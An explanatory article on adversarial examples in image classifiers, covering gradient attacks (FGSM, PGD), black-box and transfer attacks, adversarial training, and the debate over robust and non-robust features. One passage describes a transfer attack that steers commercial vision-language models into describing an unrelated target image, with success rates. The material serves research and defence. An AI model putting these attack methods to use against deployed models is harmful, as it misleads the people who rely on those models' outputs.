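# Robust and Non-Robust Features in Adversarial Examples, and Defences That Misdirect Attackers

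## What is an adversarial example, and how does an attacker make one?

An adversarial example is an input to which someone has made a small, deliberate change so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong answer. The best-studied cases are photographs. For example, a person still recognises a school bus in the changed picture, but an image classifier that labelled the original correctly now gives it a different label, often with high confidence. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). In their best-known demonstration, they altered unrelated photographs so that a network labelled every one "ostrich".

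*A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2025) defines an adversarial example as an altered picture that changes the model's answer but not a human annotator's, and that is close to the original by the annotator's standards. Nobody has a good formula for that last condition, so researchers use a simpler measure of distance instead.

### Classifiers, losses and datasets

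An image classifier turns the numbers that encode a picture into raw scores called logits, one per class. The softmax function converts the logits to probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. Suppose a three-class model gives a picture of a cat the logits 3 for "cat", 2 for "dog" and −1 for "ship". The probabilities are about 72%, 27% and 1%, so the model classifies the picture as "cat".

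The loss measures how badly the model did. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct class. In this example, the loss is about 0.33. Swapping the logits for "cat" and "dog" would raise it to 1.33.

Standard training lowers a model's average loss over a large set of labelled pictures. The training algorithm repeatedly computes the gradient of the loss, which is the direction of change in the model's parameters that raises the loss fastest, and moves the parameters a little the opposite way. An attacker can instead hold the parameters fixed, compute the gradient with respect to the pixels, and change the picture in the direction that raises the loss.

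Most of the experiments on this subject use one of five datasets:

- MNIST: 70,000 small greyscale scans of handwritten digits.
- SVHN (Street View House Numbers): colour crops of single digits from photographs of house numbers, 32 by 32 pixels each.
- CIFAR-10: 60,000 colour photographs, also 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks.
- ImageNet: more than a million larger photographs, usually in 1,000 classes.
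- Restricted ImageNet: part of ImageNet, regrouped into nine broad classes of animal (dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab, insect), because training a robust model on the whole of ImageNet is hard and expensive.

### The perturbation budget

Without a limit on the change, an attacker could paste in a picture of something else. The perturbation budget, ε, sets this limit, and its value is meaningful only alongside the norm used to measure the change.

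The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single number in the picture. Digital images usually store the red, green and blue of each pixel as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so a limit of ε = 8/255 lets the attacker move each number up or down by at most eight steps. A red value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128. Eight steps is about 3% of the range, and the attacker can change all 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 picture by that much at once.

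The L2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) uses an L2 budget of 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 3 for Restricted ImageNet, with pixel values rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 picture, a budget of 0.5 changes each number by a little over two steps out of 255. An attacker could also use the whole budget on one number and change it by half its range. The two norms therefore permit rather different attacks, and figures for one do not apply to the other.

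Both are rough approximations of "too small to notice". An attacker who sticks a printed patch on a road sign changes a few pixels completely, which a small L∞ budget would not allow. Chattopadhyay and colleagues list dozens of such physical attacks, with stickers, patterned clothing and projected light. Research on features and decoys mostly uses norms because they define the problem precisely.

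### Attacks that follow the gradient

Szegedy and colleagues found their examples with a slow optimisation procedure. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced it with a single step, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

$$x_{adv} = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

Here x is the picture, y its correct label, θ the model's parameters and L the loss. For each number in the picture, the attacker checks only whether raising it would raise or lower the loss, then moves it by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss.

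Why such a crude step works is easiest to see in a linear model, whose score is a weighted sum of the inputs. If there are n inputs and the weights have average size m, the best attack within an L∞ budget of ε shifts the score by εmn. For a fixed budget, the shift therefore grows with the number of inputs. If m = 0.01 and ε = 8/255, the score moves by about 1 on a CIFAR-10 picture and by about 47 on a 224-by-224 colour photograph, which has some 150,000 inputs. Random noise of the same size changes the score very little, because its positive and negative effects mostly cancel.

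Neural networks are not linear, but over short distances the approximation turned out to be good enough to do damage. On MNIST, with ε = 0.25 on the 0-to-1 scale, Goodfellow and colleagues took a type of network that misread about 1% of ordinary digits and raised its error rate to 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6% in the wrong answers. (A budget of 0.25 sounds enormous. MNIST pixels are close to pure black or white, though, and people read the altered digits without trouble.)

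Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps where FGSM takes one. The attacker starts from a random point within the budget, takes a step of size α in the FGSM direction, recomputes the gradient at the new point, and repeats. Whenever a step would leave the permitted region, the attacker moves the picture back to the nearest point inside it:

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi\left(x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x_t, y)\right)\right)$$

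The symbol Π stands for that last correction, the projection. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, measured how much the extra steps strengthen the attack. A CIFAR-10 network that they had trained to resist attack classified 87.3% of unmodified test pictures correctly. At ε = 8/255, its accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. They also restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures and found that the runs ended at very similar losses. They therefore conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better than PGD, although a few isolated points with higher loss could still exist. This conjecture explains why PGD became the default test.

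Both attacks, as given here, are untargeted, meaning that the attacker accepts any wrong label. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks the wrong label in advance and lowers the loss for that label instead of raising the loss for the correct one. Targeted attacks are usually harder. Wang, Ge and colleagues' *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026) benchmarks more than a hundred attacks, allowing 10 steps for untargeted attacks and 300 for targeted ones.

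### What the attacker can see

FGSM and PGD need the gradient, and computing it exactly requires the model's parameters. An attacker who has them can make a white-box attack. The parameters of most deployed models are not public, and a black-box attacker sees only the model's outputs.

One option is to query the model repeatedly. In a score-based attack, the model returns its logits or probabilities, and the attacker can estimate the gradient by changing the picture slightly and measuring how the scores change. In a decision-based attack, the model returns only the final label. The attacker can start with a picture that the model already gets wrong and gradually move it towards the original, checking at each step that the label is still wrong. Both attacks can take thousands of queries, which cost money and may alert the model's owner.

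The other option is a transfer attack, which doesn't require access to the target model's gradient. The attacker trains or downloads a surrogate, which is a different model for the same kind of task. With full white-box access to the surrogate, the attacker uses its gradient to make adversarial examples, then submits them to the target. The attacker need not query the target while preparing the attack. This can work because adversarial examples made on one model very often fool others too, for reasons that researchers still dispute.

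Success on the surrogate doesn't reliably predict success on the target. Wang and colleagues made examples on one ImageNet network, ResNet-50, with ε = 16/255. FGSM fooled ResNet-50 on 49.2% of pictures, and an iterated version fooled it on 99.6%. But on a second network, VGG-16, the single-step attack succeeded more often, on 54.6% of pictures compared with 36.5% for the iterated attack. The choice of surrogate also matters. The resistant CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had 87.3% accuracy on unmodified pictures. Seven-step PGD examples from an independently trained copy cut this to 64.2%, while examples from a copy with standard training cut it only to 86.0%.

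Transfer attacks still work on the strongest commercial models. In *Beyond Random Starts*, Shahgir, Khan and colleagues (2026) attacked vision-language models, which take a picture and answer in text. They adjusted each picture until five freely available image encoders (networks that summarise a picture as a list of numbers) gave it nearly the same summary as an unrelated target picture. Then they asked the commercial models for a one-sentence description of the adjusted picture, and another language model judged whether the description matched the target. On their main test set, the attack succeeded on 36.8% of pictures for GPT-6.1 Sol, 50.7% for Gemini 4 Argon and 72.1% for Claude Opus 5.5, with the models' reasoning switched off or set low. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) shows a photograph of a pizza that models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all described in terms of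 elephants.

The first of these studies used a budget of 16/255, twice the usual figure for CIFAR-10. When Shahgir and colleagues attacked six open models using three surrogate encoders, their average success rate was 69.0% at 16/255 and 25.4% at 8/255.

### Adversarial training

The most direct defence is to train on the attacks. Mądry and colleagues wrote this down as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

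In the inner maximisation, the attacker finds the permitted change δ that most raises the loss for a given model and picture. The trainer handles the outer minimisation by choosing parameters that keep this worst-case loss low on average. In practice, the trainer runs PGD on every batch of pictures, updates the parameters on the perturbed versions, and repeats this with new attacks on the updated model.

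Adversarial training with weaker attacks had mixed results. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained an MNIST network on FGSM examples, its error rate under FGSM fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, whereas training on random noise of the same size left it at 86% or more. But Mądry and colleagues found that, when larger perturbations were allowed, networks trained on FGSM examples had no resistance to PGD. The networks had overfitted to the narrow set of pictures that the one-step attack produces.

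Adversarial training with PGD in the inner loop makes a classifier much more robust. Ilyas and colleagues report that a standard CIFAR-10 classifier falls from 95.25% accuracy to 4.49% under an L2 budget of 0.25, and to zero at 0.5. Their adversarially trained classifier scores 82.48% at 0.25 and 70.90% at 0.5. Its accuracy on unmodified pictures is 90.83%, over four points lower than the standard classifier's, and training takes several times as much computation because every update includes an attack.

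Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so a published robust accuracy is the accuracy under the best attack that someone tried, and a better attack can only lower it. The usual tests are PGD and AutoAttack, which is a fixed set of four attacks. *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses both as reference points but does not treat either as ground truth.

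### Explanations before 2019

From the start, researchers did not know why networks were so fragile. Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples as rare "pockets" that ordinary data almost never reach, and early commentators blamed extreme nonlinearity and overfitting. Goodfellow and colleagues argued instead that networks are too linear, so many tiny changes add up as they do in a weighted sum. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) later reported evidence against the strict form of that idea. It found that a picture and its FGSM version lie on different linear pieces of the network, and that the network is less linear in the adversarial direction than in a random one. Thomas Tanay and Lewis Griffin returned to overfitting, with a model in which the boundary between classes tilts until it lies close to the data. Others argued from geometry that, for some distributions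 of data in very many dimensions, any boundary passes near most points, so no classifier could be robust. Ilyas and colleagues object that this cannot be the full explanation, because adversarial training does produce fairly robust classifiers. Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues pointed to a shortage of data, with a theoretical example in which one sample is enough to learn an accurate classifier but a robust one needs a number of samples that grows with the square root of the dimension. Much of this work treated adversarial examples as aberrations caused by high dimensions or by chance patterns in the training set, whereas Ilyas and colleagues traced them to patterns that really do predict the label.

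## What makes a feature robust or non-robust?

A pattern can predict the label well and still be easy to reverse. To make this precise, Ilyas and colleagues define two measurements of the same pattern, one on ordinary pictures and one on pictures that an attacker has changed. Their definitions are for a problem with two classes, such as cat and dog, where the label y is +1 or −1.

A feature here is any function f that takes a picture x and returns a number. It might measure how furry the animal looks, or it might be a weighted sum of pixels that means nothing to a person. Each feature is shifted and scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data, because otherwise multiplying a feature by ten would make it look ten times as useful.

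### Usefulness with and without an attacker

Ilyas and colleagues call a feature ρ-useful, for some ρ > 0, if it agrees with the label on average:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[y \cdot f(x)\right] \ge \rho$$

Here D is the distribution the labelled pictures come from. The product y·f(x) is positive whenever the feature and the label have the same sign. Its average cannot exceed 1 because of the scaling.

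Now suppose that an attacker may add to each picture any change δ from a permitted set Δ(x), such as all changes within an L2 budget. The feature is γ-robustly useful, for some γ > 0, if

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\right] \ge \gamma$$

The symbol inf stands for the lowest value the attacker can reach, and the attacker may choose a different δ for each picture. A useful, non-robust feature is ρ-useful for some ρ clearly above zero, but is not γ-robustly useful for any γ ≥ 0. Its worst-case average is therefore negative, so under attack it points towards the wrong class. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) extends the idea to many classes, where a feature that indicates one class is non-robust if, after the worst permitted change, it correlates with another class instead.

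A two-input example shows how the measurements can conflict. Let x₁ have mean 2y and standard deviation 1, and let x₂ have mean 0.1y and standard deviation 0.02. The attacker may change each input by up to 0.25.

Scaling x₁ means dividing it by the square root of its average square, √(2² + 1²) = √5, so its usefulness is 2/√5, or about 0.89. For x₂ the divisor is √(0.1² + 0.02²), about 0.102, and the usefulness is about 0.98. The attacker does best by pushing both inputs by 0.25 towards the wrong class, which reduces the usefulness to (2 − 0.25)/√5 for x₁ and (0.1 − 0.25)/0.102 for x₂.

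| Feature | Usefulness | Usefulness under attack | Accuracy of its sign | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.89 | 0.78 | 97.7% | 96.0% |
| x₂ | 0.98 | −1.47 | over 99.99% | practically 0% |

So x₂ is the better predictor only when nobody attacks it. A value below −1 is possible because the attack moves x₂ far outside its usual range. A change of 0.25 is a quarter of a standard deviation for x₁ but 12.5 standard deviations for x₂. Whether a feature is non-robust also depends on the attacker's budget. If the attacker could change each input by only 0.05, both features would be robust.

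### Why the training method matters

In this framework a classifier multiplies each of its features by a weight, adds up the results with a constant b, and takes the sign of the total. In a deep network, the features are the outputs of the second-to-last layer. Ilyas and colleagues use a deliberately simple loss:

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[y\left(b+\sum_f w_f\, f(x)\right)\right]$$

When the classes are equally common, the constant drops out and the loss is minus the sum of each feature's weight times its usefulness, which in the example is −(0.89w₁ + 0.98w₂). This loss doesn't depend on what an attacker could do. Without a cap on the overall size of the weights, it could fall forever. With a cap, standard training gives x₂ slightly more weight than x₁.

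Adversarial training minimises the worst-case loss instead. For positive weights, this loss is −0.78w₁ + 1.47w₂, so any positive weight on x₂ increases it. A negative weight does not help either, because the attacker would push x₂ the other way, so the best weight for x₂ is zero.

The same thing happens if the aim is to make as few errors as possible, rather than to minimise this loss, which real classifiers do not use. *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification* (Dan, Wei and Ravikumar, 2020) restates an earlier result that gives the exact form of the best robust classifier when each class is a Gaussian cloud (a normal distribution in several dimensions). The method is to move the two class means as close together as the budget allows, measuring closeness relative to the spread of the data, and then build the best standard classifier for the moved means.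 Here the mean of x₁ shrinks from 2 to 1.75 and that of x₂ from 0.1 to 0. Dividing each mean by its variance gives the weights on the unscaled inputs, which are (2, 250) for the best standard classifier and (1.75, 0) for the best robust one. The standard classifier is almost never wrong on ordinary data but almost always wrong under attack. The robust one is right 97.7% of the time on ordinary data and 96.0% under attack.

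Robustness therefore lowers ordinary accuracy by 2.3 percentage points in this example. *The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification* (Mousavi Hosseini, Abouei and Rohban, 2021) shows that, for two Gaussian clouds and a small enough L∞ budget ε, this loss grows at worst with the square of ε. Halving a small budget would cut the worst-case loss to about a quarter. However, the bound would cover this example only up to a budget of about 0.06, well below the 0.25 used here.

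A photograph is unlikely to contain one pixel as informative as x₂, but the fragile signal could be spread thinly over many inputs. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) had already analysed this case. In its model, one input equals the label y 95% of the time and −y otherwise. Every other input has a mean of ηy, with η small, and a standard deviation of 1, so it is nearly useless on its own. With 10,000 such inputs and η = 0.04, their average has the wrong sign only about three times in 100,000. But an attacker who can change each input by 0.08 can shift every mean from 0.04y to −0.04y, and the average is then wrong as often as it used to be right.

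Tsipras and colleagues proved that in this setting any classifier with 99% accuracy on ordinary data has at most 19% accuracy under attack. They also proved that standard training gives a linear classifier (a support vector machine) over 99% accuracy on ordinary data and under 1% under attack, and that adversarial training gives it 95% on both because it then relies on the one reliable input. These results assume that the learner trains on the full distribution, so collecting more data would not help.

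A model's use of non-robust features does not by itself prove that accuracy required them, and the framework does not need that stronger conclusion. Ilyas and colleagues point out that in some very similar problems a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists, yet standard training still produces an accurate but fragile one.

### Two Gaussians and two ways of measuring distance

The shifts of 0.25 standard deviations in x₁ and 12.5 in x₂ are the same physical change. Ilyas and colleagues generalise this observation in the second main part of their theory. Each class is again a Gaussian cloud, with mean yμ\* and a shared covariance matrix Σ\*, which records how widely the data vary in each direction. Training selects the mean μ and covariance Σ that make the data most probable, which are those with the lowest negative log-likelihood. The resulting classifier labels an input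 x with the sign of xᵀΣ⁻¹μ.

Dividing by the covariance gives the Mahalanobis distance, which measures a change in standard deviations of the data. A small step in a direction where the data hardly vary is therefore large in this metric. The attacker's perturbation is limited in the L2 norm, which counts all directions equally. Ilyas and colleagues attribute vulnerability to the mismatch between the two metrics. Where they disagree, an attacker can make a small change to the pixels that is large in the metric the classifier uses.

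Their Theorem 1 puts a number on the mismatch. To keep the algebra manageable, it replaces the fixed budget with a price. The attacker may make any change but pays for its size, at a rate C. As printed, the theorem charges C‖δ‖₂, in proportion to the length of the change. That cannot be right. The loss grows with the square of the change, so an attacker who paid only in proportion to length could always gain by going further, and there would be no maximum. The proof in Appendix E works if the price is proportional to the squared length:

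$$\max_\delta \; (v+\delta)^\top \Sigma_*^{-1}(v+\delta) - C\|\delta\|_2^2, \qquad v = x - y\mu_*$$

The best change is then δ = (CΣ\* − I)⁻¹v, where I is the identity matrix. It exaggerates whatever deviation from the class mean the picture already has, and does so most in the directions where the data vary least. (C must be larger than one divided by the smallest variance, or the attacker again has no reason to stop.) For a standard model that has learned the true mean and covariance, the average loss rises by

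$$\mathcal{L}_{adv}-\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{tr}\left[\left(I + (C\,\Sigma_* - I)^{-1}\right)^2\right] - d$$

where d is the number of inputs and tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. The theorem's second half concerns distributions with the same total variance. Among them, the increase is smallest when the variance is equal in every direction, so that the cloud is round.

Take two inputs and C = 4. If the covariance is diag(1, 1), each direction adds (4/3)² − 1, and the total is 1.56. Now stretch the cloud to diag(1.5, 0.5), which has the same total variance. The wide direction adds only 0.44 but the narrow one adds 3, for a total of 3.44. (The proof also drops a factor of ½ from the Gaussian log-likelihood. Restoring it would halve both totals and leave the comparison as it was.)

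The formula doesn't contain μ\*, so it doesn't depend on the distance between the classes. It measures how improbable the attacked pictures become under the model, not how many the model gets wrong. Dan and colleagues study errors directly, and one of their examples shows how much the means can matter. They compare two problems with d inputs, each with variance 1, and an L∞ budget of 6/√d. In the first problem the class means are ±6/√d in every input, and in the second they are ±6 in a single input and zero elsewhere. Without an attacker the two are equally easy, with about one error in a billion. With an attacker, no classifier can beat guessing on the first problem, while the second stays almost as easy as before when d is large. The clouds are perfectly round in both problems, so the difference comes from how far the L∞ budget lets the attacker move a point along the direction between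 the classes. A full account of mismatch therefore has to include that direction as well as the covariance.

Theorem 2 describes what adversarial training learns in the same model. The learned mean is still the true mean. For budgets below some threshold, the learned covariance is

$$\Sigma_r = \tfrac{1}{2}\Sigma_* + \tfrac{1}{\lambda} I + \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{\lambda}\Sigma_* + \tfrac{1}{4}\Sigma_*^2}$$

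When the budget ε is close to zero, λ is very large and the formula gives back Σ\*. As ε grows, λ falls and the learned covariance moves towards a multiple of the identity, so the classifier's metric becomes a blend of the data's metric and the attacker's.

Take the stretched covariance diag(1.5, 0.5) and λ = 4, at which the attacker typically changes a picture by about 0.31. The learned covariance is then about diag(1.97, 0.93). The model overstates the variance in both directions, but proportionally more in the narrow one, whose weight relative to the wide one drops from 3 to about 2.1. Theorem 2 is about a slightly different attacker, who must use one linear rule for all pictures and whose budget limits the average change instead of the change to each picture. Ilyas and colleagues argue that this difference disappears as the number of inputs grows.

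In this model, adversarial training reduces the weight on a fragile direction but doesn't remove it, whereas the error-minimising classifier in the earlier example dropped x₂ altogether. The results differ because this model is trained to fit the data as a Gaussian, not to minimise classification error. It has to give every direction a finite variance, and so some weight wherever the means differ. Ilyas and colleagues read the theorem as saying that adversarial training imposes a prior, a preference for features that agree with a notion of similarity that people chose.

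### Does the definition pick out the right features?

Gabriel Goh tested the definition on the simplest features there are. For a linear feature, a weighted sum aᵀx scaled to unit variance, Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, split robust usefulness into two terms:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\inf_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} y f(x+\delta)\right] = \mathbb{E}[y f(x)] - \varepsilon\,\frac{\|a\|_*}{\|a\|_\Sigma}$$

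The numerator ‖a‖\* is the most that a change of size one can move the weighted sum. Against an L∞ attacker, it is the sum of the absolute weights. The denominator is the standard deviation of the weighted sum over the data. For x₂, the second term is 0.25/0.102, or 2.45, and subtracting it from 0.98 gives the −1.47 in the table.

Goh then looked for useful, non-robust features in CIFAR-10 pictures of trucks and frogs. Goh considered the singular vectors of the data, which are uncorrelated directions in which the pictures vary, but none was both useful and non-robust because the less robust, fine-grained directions were also less useful. Combining directions produced such features in two ways. The first is to add up many weak, fragile features, as in the model of Tsipras and colleagues. Goh considered the first way closest to what Ilyas and colleagues had in mind. The second is to add a fragile,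 useless feature to a robust, useful one.

We can reproduce contamination with the numbers above by keeping x₁ and adding an input x₃ that is unrelated to the label, with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.02. The feature x₁ + 20x₃, once scaled, has a usefulness of 0.88, nearly that of x₁ alone. Under attack, its usefulness falls to −1.43. By the definition, this is a useful, non-robust feature, although only x₁ is predictive and x₃ causes nearly all the fragility. An attacker who exploits that fragility does not reverse any predictive pattern in the data. The fault is the weight of 20 on a meaningless input, which we would normally call a bug. So the definition includes the kind of case that the theory was supposed to exclude.

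Ilyas and colleagues accept this point, which their paper already concedes in a remark. In *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), they answer that their experiments rule out a possibility that their definition leaves open. In the relevant experiment, they alter each training picture to push a classifier towards a wrong class, relabel the picture with that class, and train a new classifier on the altered pictures. The new classifier does well on ordinary pictures.

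The toy inputs show why contaminated features could not produce that outcome. After an attack and a relabelling, x₁ still indicates the old class, so it is backwards relative to the new label. The useless x₃ has moved by 0.25 towards the new label and now appears to predict it very well. A classifier trained on these two inputs would rely on x₃, which is uninformative on ordinary data, and would be right only about 39% of the time. If x₃ is replaced with the fragile but useful x₂, the new classifier is almost always right despite having learned x₁ backwards, because x₂ agrees with the new label after the attack and with the true label on ordinary data. Goh agrees that the experiments separate the two cases, and says that finding a short definition that does the same is an open problem.

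The reply is convincing about what the experiments show, but contamination may still be common in real networks. Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Feature Purification*, proved that for certain data, standard training of a two-layer network learns mostly robust features, each with a small added component that correlates with the average of the training data. This component, which they call a "dense mixture", has little effect on how the network handles ordinary images, but a small change to an image along its direction fools the network. Adversarial training mostly removes these mixtures and leaves most of each feature intact. The mixtures resemble Goh's second construction, except that they come from the structure of the data and from gradient descent, and do not depend on a particular network's random initialization. Something that resembles a bug could therefore appear in every network trained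 on the same data.

Preetum Nakkiran raises a deeper objection in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (2019), which calls the definition "vacuous" because every distribution has non-robust features in this sense. For any robust feature, one can build a non-robust twin that matches it on every picture the distribution can produce and reverses it on the points in between. If the data leave no gaps, the twin can instead reverse the feature only at points whose coordinates are all rational numbers. A continuous distribution produces such points with probability zero, but an attacker can always find one nearby. The twin is therefore exactly as useful as the original but fails under the smallest attack. So the statement "this dataset contains useful, non-robust features" is true of every dataset that contains a useful robust feature, not just datasets of photographs.

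This seems right as a point about the definition, which is too permissive in counting any function as a feature. Ilyas and colleagues' reply to Goh applies here too. They meant the framework to describe and predict their experiments, and the experiments establish something stronger. A new classifier could not learn anything about ordinary pictures from a twin that differs from a robust feature only off the data. The formal definition is too weak to express the substantive empirical claim, which is that trained networks rely on fragile patterns that carry real information about the class.

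Later authors have mostly dealt with the problem by limiting what counts as a feature. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) counts only the units of a network's second-to-last layer. *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (2024) assumes that each class has one robust and one non-robust vector, which makes proofs possible but cannot show that real pictures have this structure. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, require a feature to correlate statistically with the data. That condition alone would not exclude Nakkiran's twin, and in practice they also test whether separately trained copies of a network respond to the same change. A review, *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), said the distinction had "remained vague" and suggested borrowing from causal statistics, which separates the causes of an outcome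 from things that merely correlate with it.

*What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?* (Tsilivis and Kempe, 2022) gives the most developed restriction on what counts as a feature. A very wide network trained in very small steps behaves like a simpler model with a fixed kernel, a function that scores how similar two pictures are. Tsilivis and Kempe break the kernel into a definite list of components and treat these as the features. They also measure usefulness by accuracy instead of correlation. They could then display individual features that were useful but non-robust, using CIFAR-10 pictures of cars and planes. The robust features tended to be the kernel's largest components, which such a network learns first.

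Keeping only the robust features of a standard model did not produce a robust classifier. During adversarial training of ordinary-sized networks, the kernel's features changed, and the robust ones also gained weight. The two-Gaussian model leaves out this change in features, because adversarial training in that model can only reweight a fixed set of directions.

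## Do image classifiers rely on non-robust features?

A dataset could contain useful, non-robust features that no trained network uses. To find out whether networks use them, Ilyas and colleagues built new versions of CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet in which, as far as they could manage, only one kind of feature, robust or non-robust, predicted the label. They trained new classifiers on these images in the standard way and tested them on ordinary photographs. If a classifier can learn to recognise ordinary photographs from data in which only non-robust features predict the label, those features must also occur in ordinary photographs.

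### Filtering pictures through a robust network

To build the robust dataset, Ilyas and colleagues start with an adversarially trained network. They take its features to be the outputs of its second-to-last layer, a list of numbers g(x) for each picture x. For each training picture x with label y, they take another training picture at random and adjust its pixels by gradient descent until the robust network gives it nearly the same numbers as x:

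$$\min_{x_r} \; \|g(x_r) - g(x)\|_2$$

The adjusted picture x_r then enters the new dataset with the label y. On CIFAR-10 this takes 1,000 steps per picture.

The random starting picture is meant to filter out non-robust features. Suppose x is a frog and the starting picture is a truck. Gradient descent adds the features of the frog that the robust network responds to, and it should leave unchanged any patterns in the truck picture that the network ignores. Because the starting picture is unrelated to the label y, those patterns don't predict y across the dataset. This argument assumes that adjusting the features the network uses doesn't disturb the others, which is only approximately true. Researchers have since found that some non-robust features remain in robust datasets.

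As a control, Ilyas and colleagues repeated the procedure with a standard network in place of the robust one. They call the result the non-robust dataset. Its pictures look much like the random starting pictures, so to a person the labels appear to be wrong. They also built both datasets from random noise instead of random photographs. On the ordinary CIFAR-10 test set, the new classifiers scored as follows (the budgets are L2):

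| Training data and method | Accuracy | Under attack, ε = 0.25 | Under attack, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pictures, standard training | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary pictures, adversarial training | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Robust dataset, standard training | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Robust dataset from noise, standard training | 84.10% | 48.27% | 29.40% |
| Non-robust dataset, standard training | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |
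| Non-robust dataset from noise, standard training | 45.60% | 1.50% | 0.0% |

The classifier trained on the robust dataset correctly classified 48.20% of attacked pictures, even though it was trained without attacks, compared with 4.49% for the classifier trained on ordinary pictures. The control shows that rebuilding the pictures does not by itself produce robustness. Ilyas and colleagues got the same results when the new classifier had a different architecture from the network used for filtering, so the pictures do not simply encode that network's weights.

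The new classifier was much less robust than the first network. At ε = 0.25, its accuracy under attack was 77.33% on its own training pictures, 62.49% on unseen pictures that had gone through the same filter, and 48.27% on ordinary test pictures. Of the 29-point drop from training pictures to ordinary test pictures, about 15 points come from overfitting and about 14 from the difference between filtered and ordinary pictures.

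A better attack could have shown that the robustness was illusory, but when Ilyas and colleagues tried up to 2,500 steps of PGD and a second loss function, accuracy fell by no more than two points. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, rebuilt the robust dataset and used AutoAttack. Their classifier kept 18.93% accuracy at an L2 budget of 0.5, close to the original 21.85%, but only about 12% at an L∞ budget of 4/255. They also found that the result depends heavily on data augmentation, the usual random flipping and cropping of training pictures. Without it, accuracy under the L2 attack was 8.24% instead of 19.49%, although accuracy on unmodified pictures fell by only four points.

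Li and colleagues conclude that a dataset of robust features is not enough to make a model robust, and that some of the vulnerability must come from the model. The numbers support this. It doesn't contradict the original paper, whose six authors later replied that they never meant to blame the dataset alone. In those replies, Engstrom and colleagues draw a narrower conclusion from the robust dataset, that no one ingredient of standard training, such as gradient descent or a particular network design, makes networks fragile whatever the data, as some researchers had suggested. The classifier trained on the robust dataset had all of these ingredients and was still partly robust.

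This experiment does not show exactly what the filter removed. A classifier trained on the non-robust dataset reaches 87.68% accuracy even though the labels look wrong, which suggests that it relies on non-robust features. But the procedure does not limit how much the pixels can change, so the pictures might also contain faint robust features of the labelled class. The relabelling experiment addresses this by keeping every change within a small limit.

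### Training on the wrong labels

Ilyas and colleagues take a picture x of class y and choose a target class t. They run 100 steps of targeted PGD to make a standard network classify the picture as t, keeping the change within their usual L2 budget (0.5 for CIFAR-10). They store the altered picture with the label t, so a person looking at the dataset might see a clear frog labelled "horse". They then train a new network from scratch on these pictures alone.

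The two datasets differ in how the target class is chosen. In the random-target dataset, every class is equally likely, so about one picture in ten keeps its true label. In the shifted-target dataset, the target is always the next class in the list, so frogs are labelled "horse" and horses are labelled "ship". Trucks, the last class in the list, are labelled "airplane", the first.

On the ordinary CIFAR-10 test set, the new network scored 63.3% after training on random targets and 43.7% after training on shifted targets. Guessing would score 10%. The network scored 55% and 44% respectively on CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set that other researchers had collected to check whether the field had tuned its methods to the old one.

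The Restricted ImageNet figures are higher, at 87.9% and 64.4%, but harder to interpret. Dogs account for 118 of the 203 original ImageNet classes in that dataset. If each of those classes has the same number of test pictures, a classifier that always answered "dog" would be right about 58% of the time. The altered labels don't push a network towards that answer, so the result is still some evidence. CIFAR-10 is the cleaner test because its classes are equal in size.

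### Why shifted labels make a stronger test

A network can do well on the random-target dataset without learning any non-robust features. Suppose a problem has two classes and a single feature of usefulness u, and the attack moves the feature by an amount s towards the target class. With random targets, the feature starts out uncorrelated with the new label, and after the attack its correlation is s. This correlation is positive however robust the feature is, so a new classifier could learn the right rule from a very slight change to a robust feature.

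Suppose that the new label is always the opposite of the true one. The feature's correlation with the new label starts at −u, and the attack raises it to s − u. This is positive only if s is greater than u, which means that the feature must be non-robust, since the attack can reverse it.

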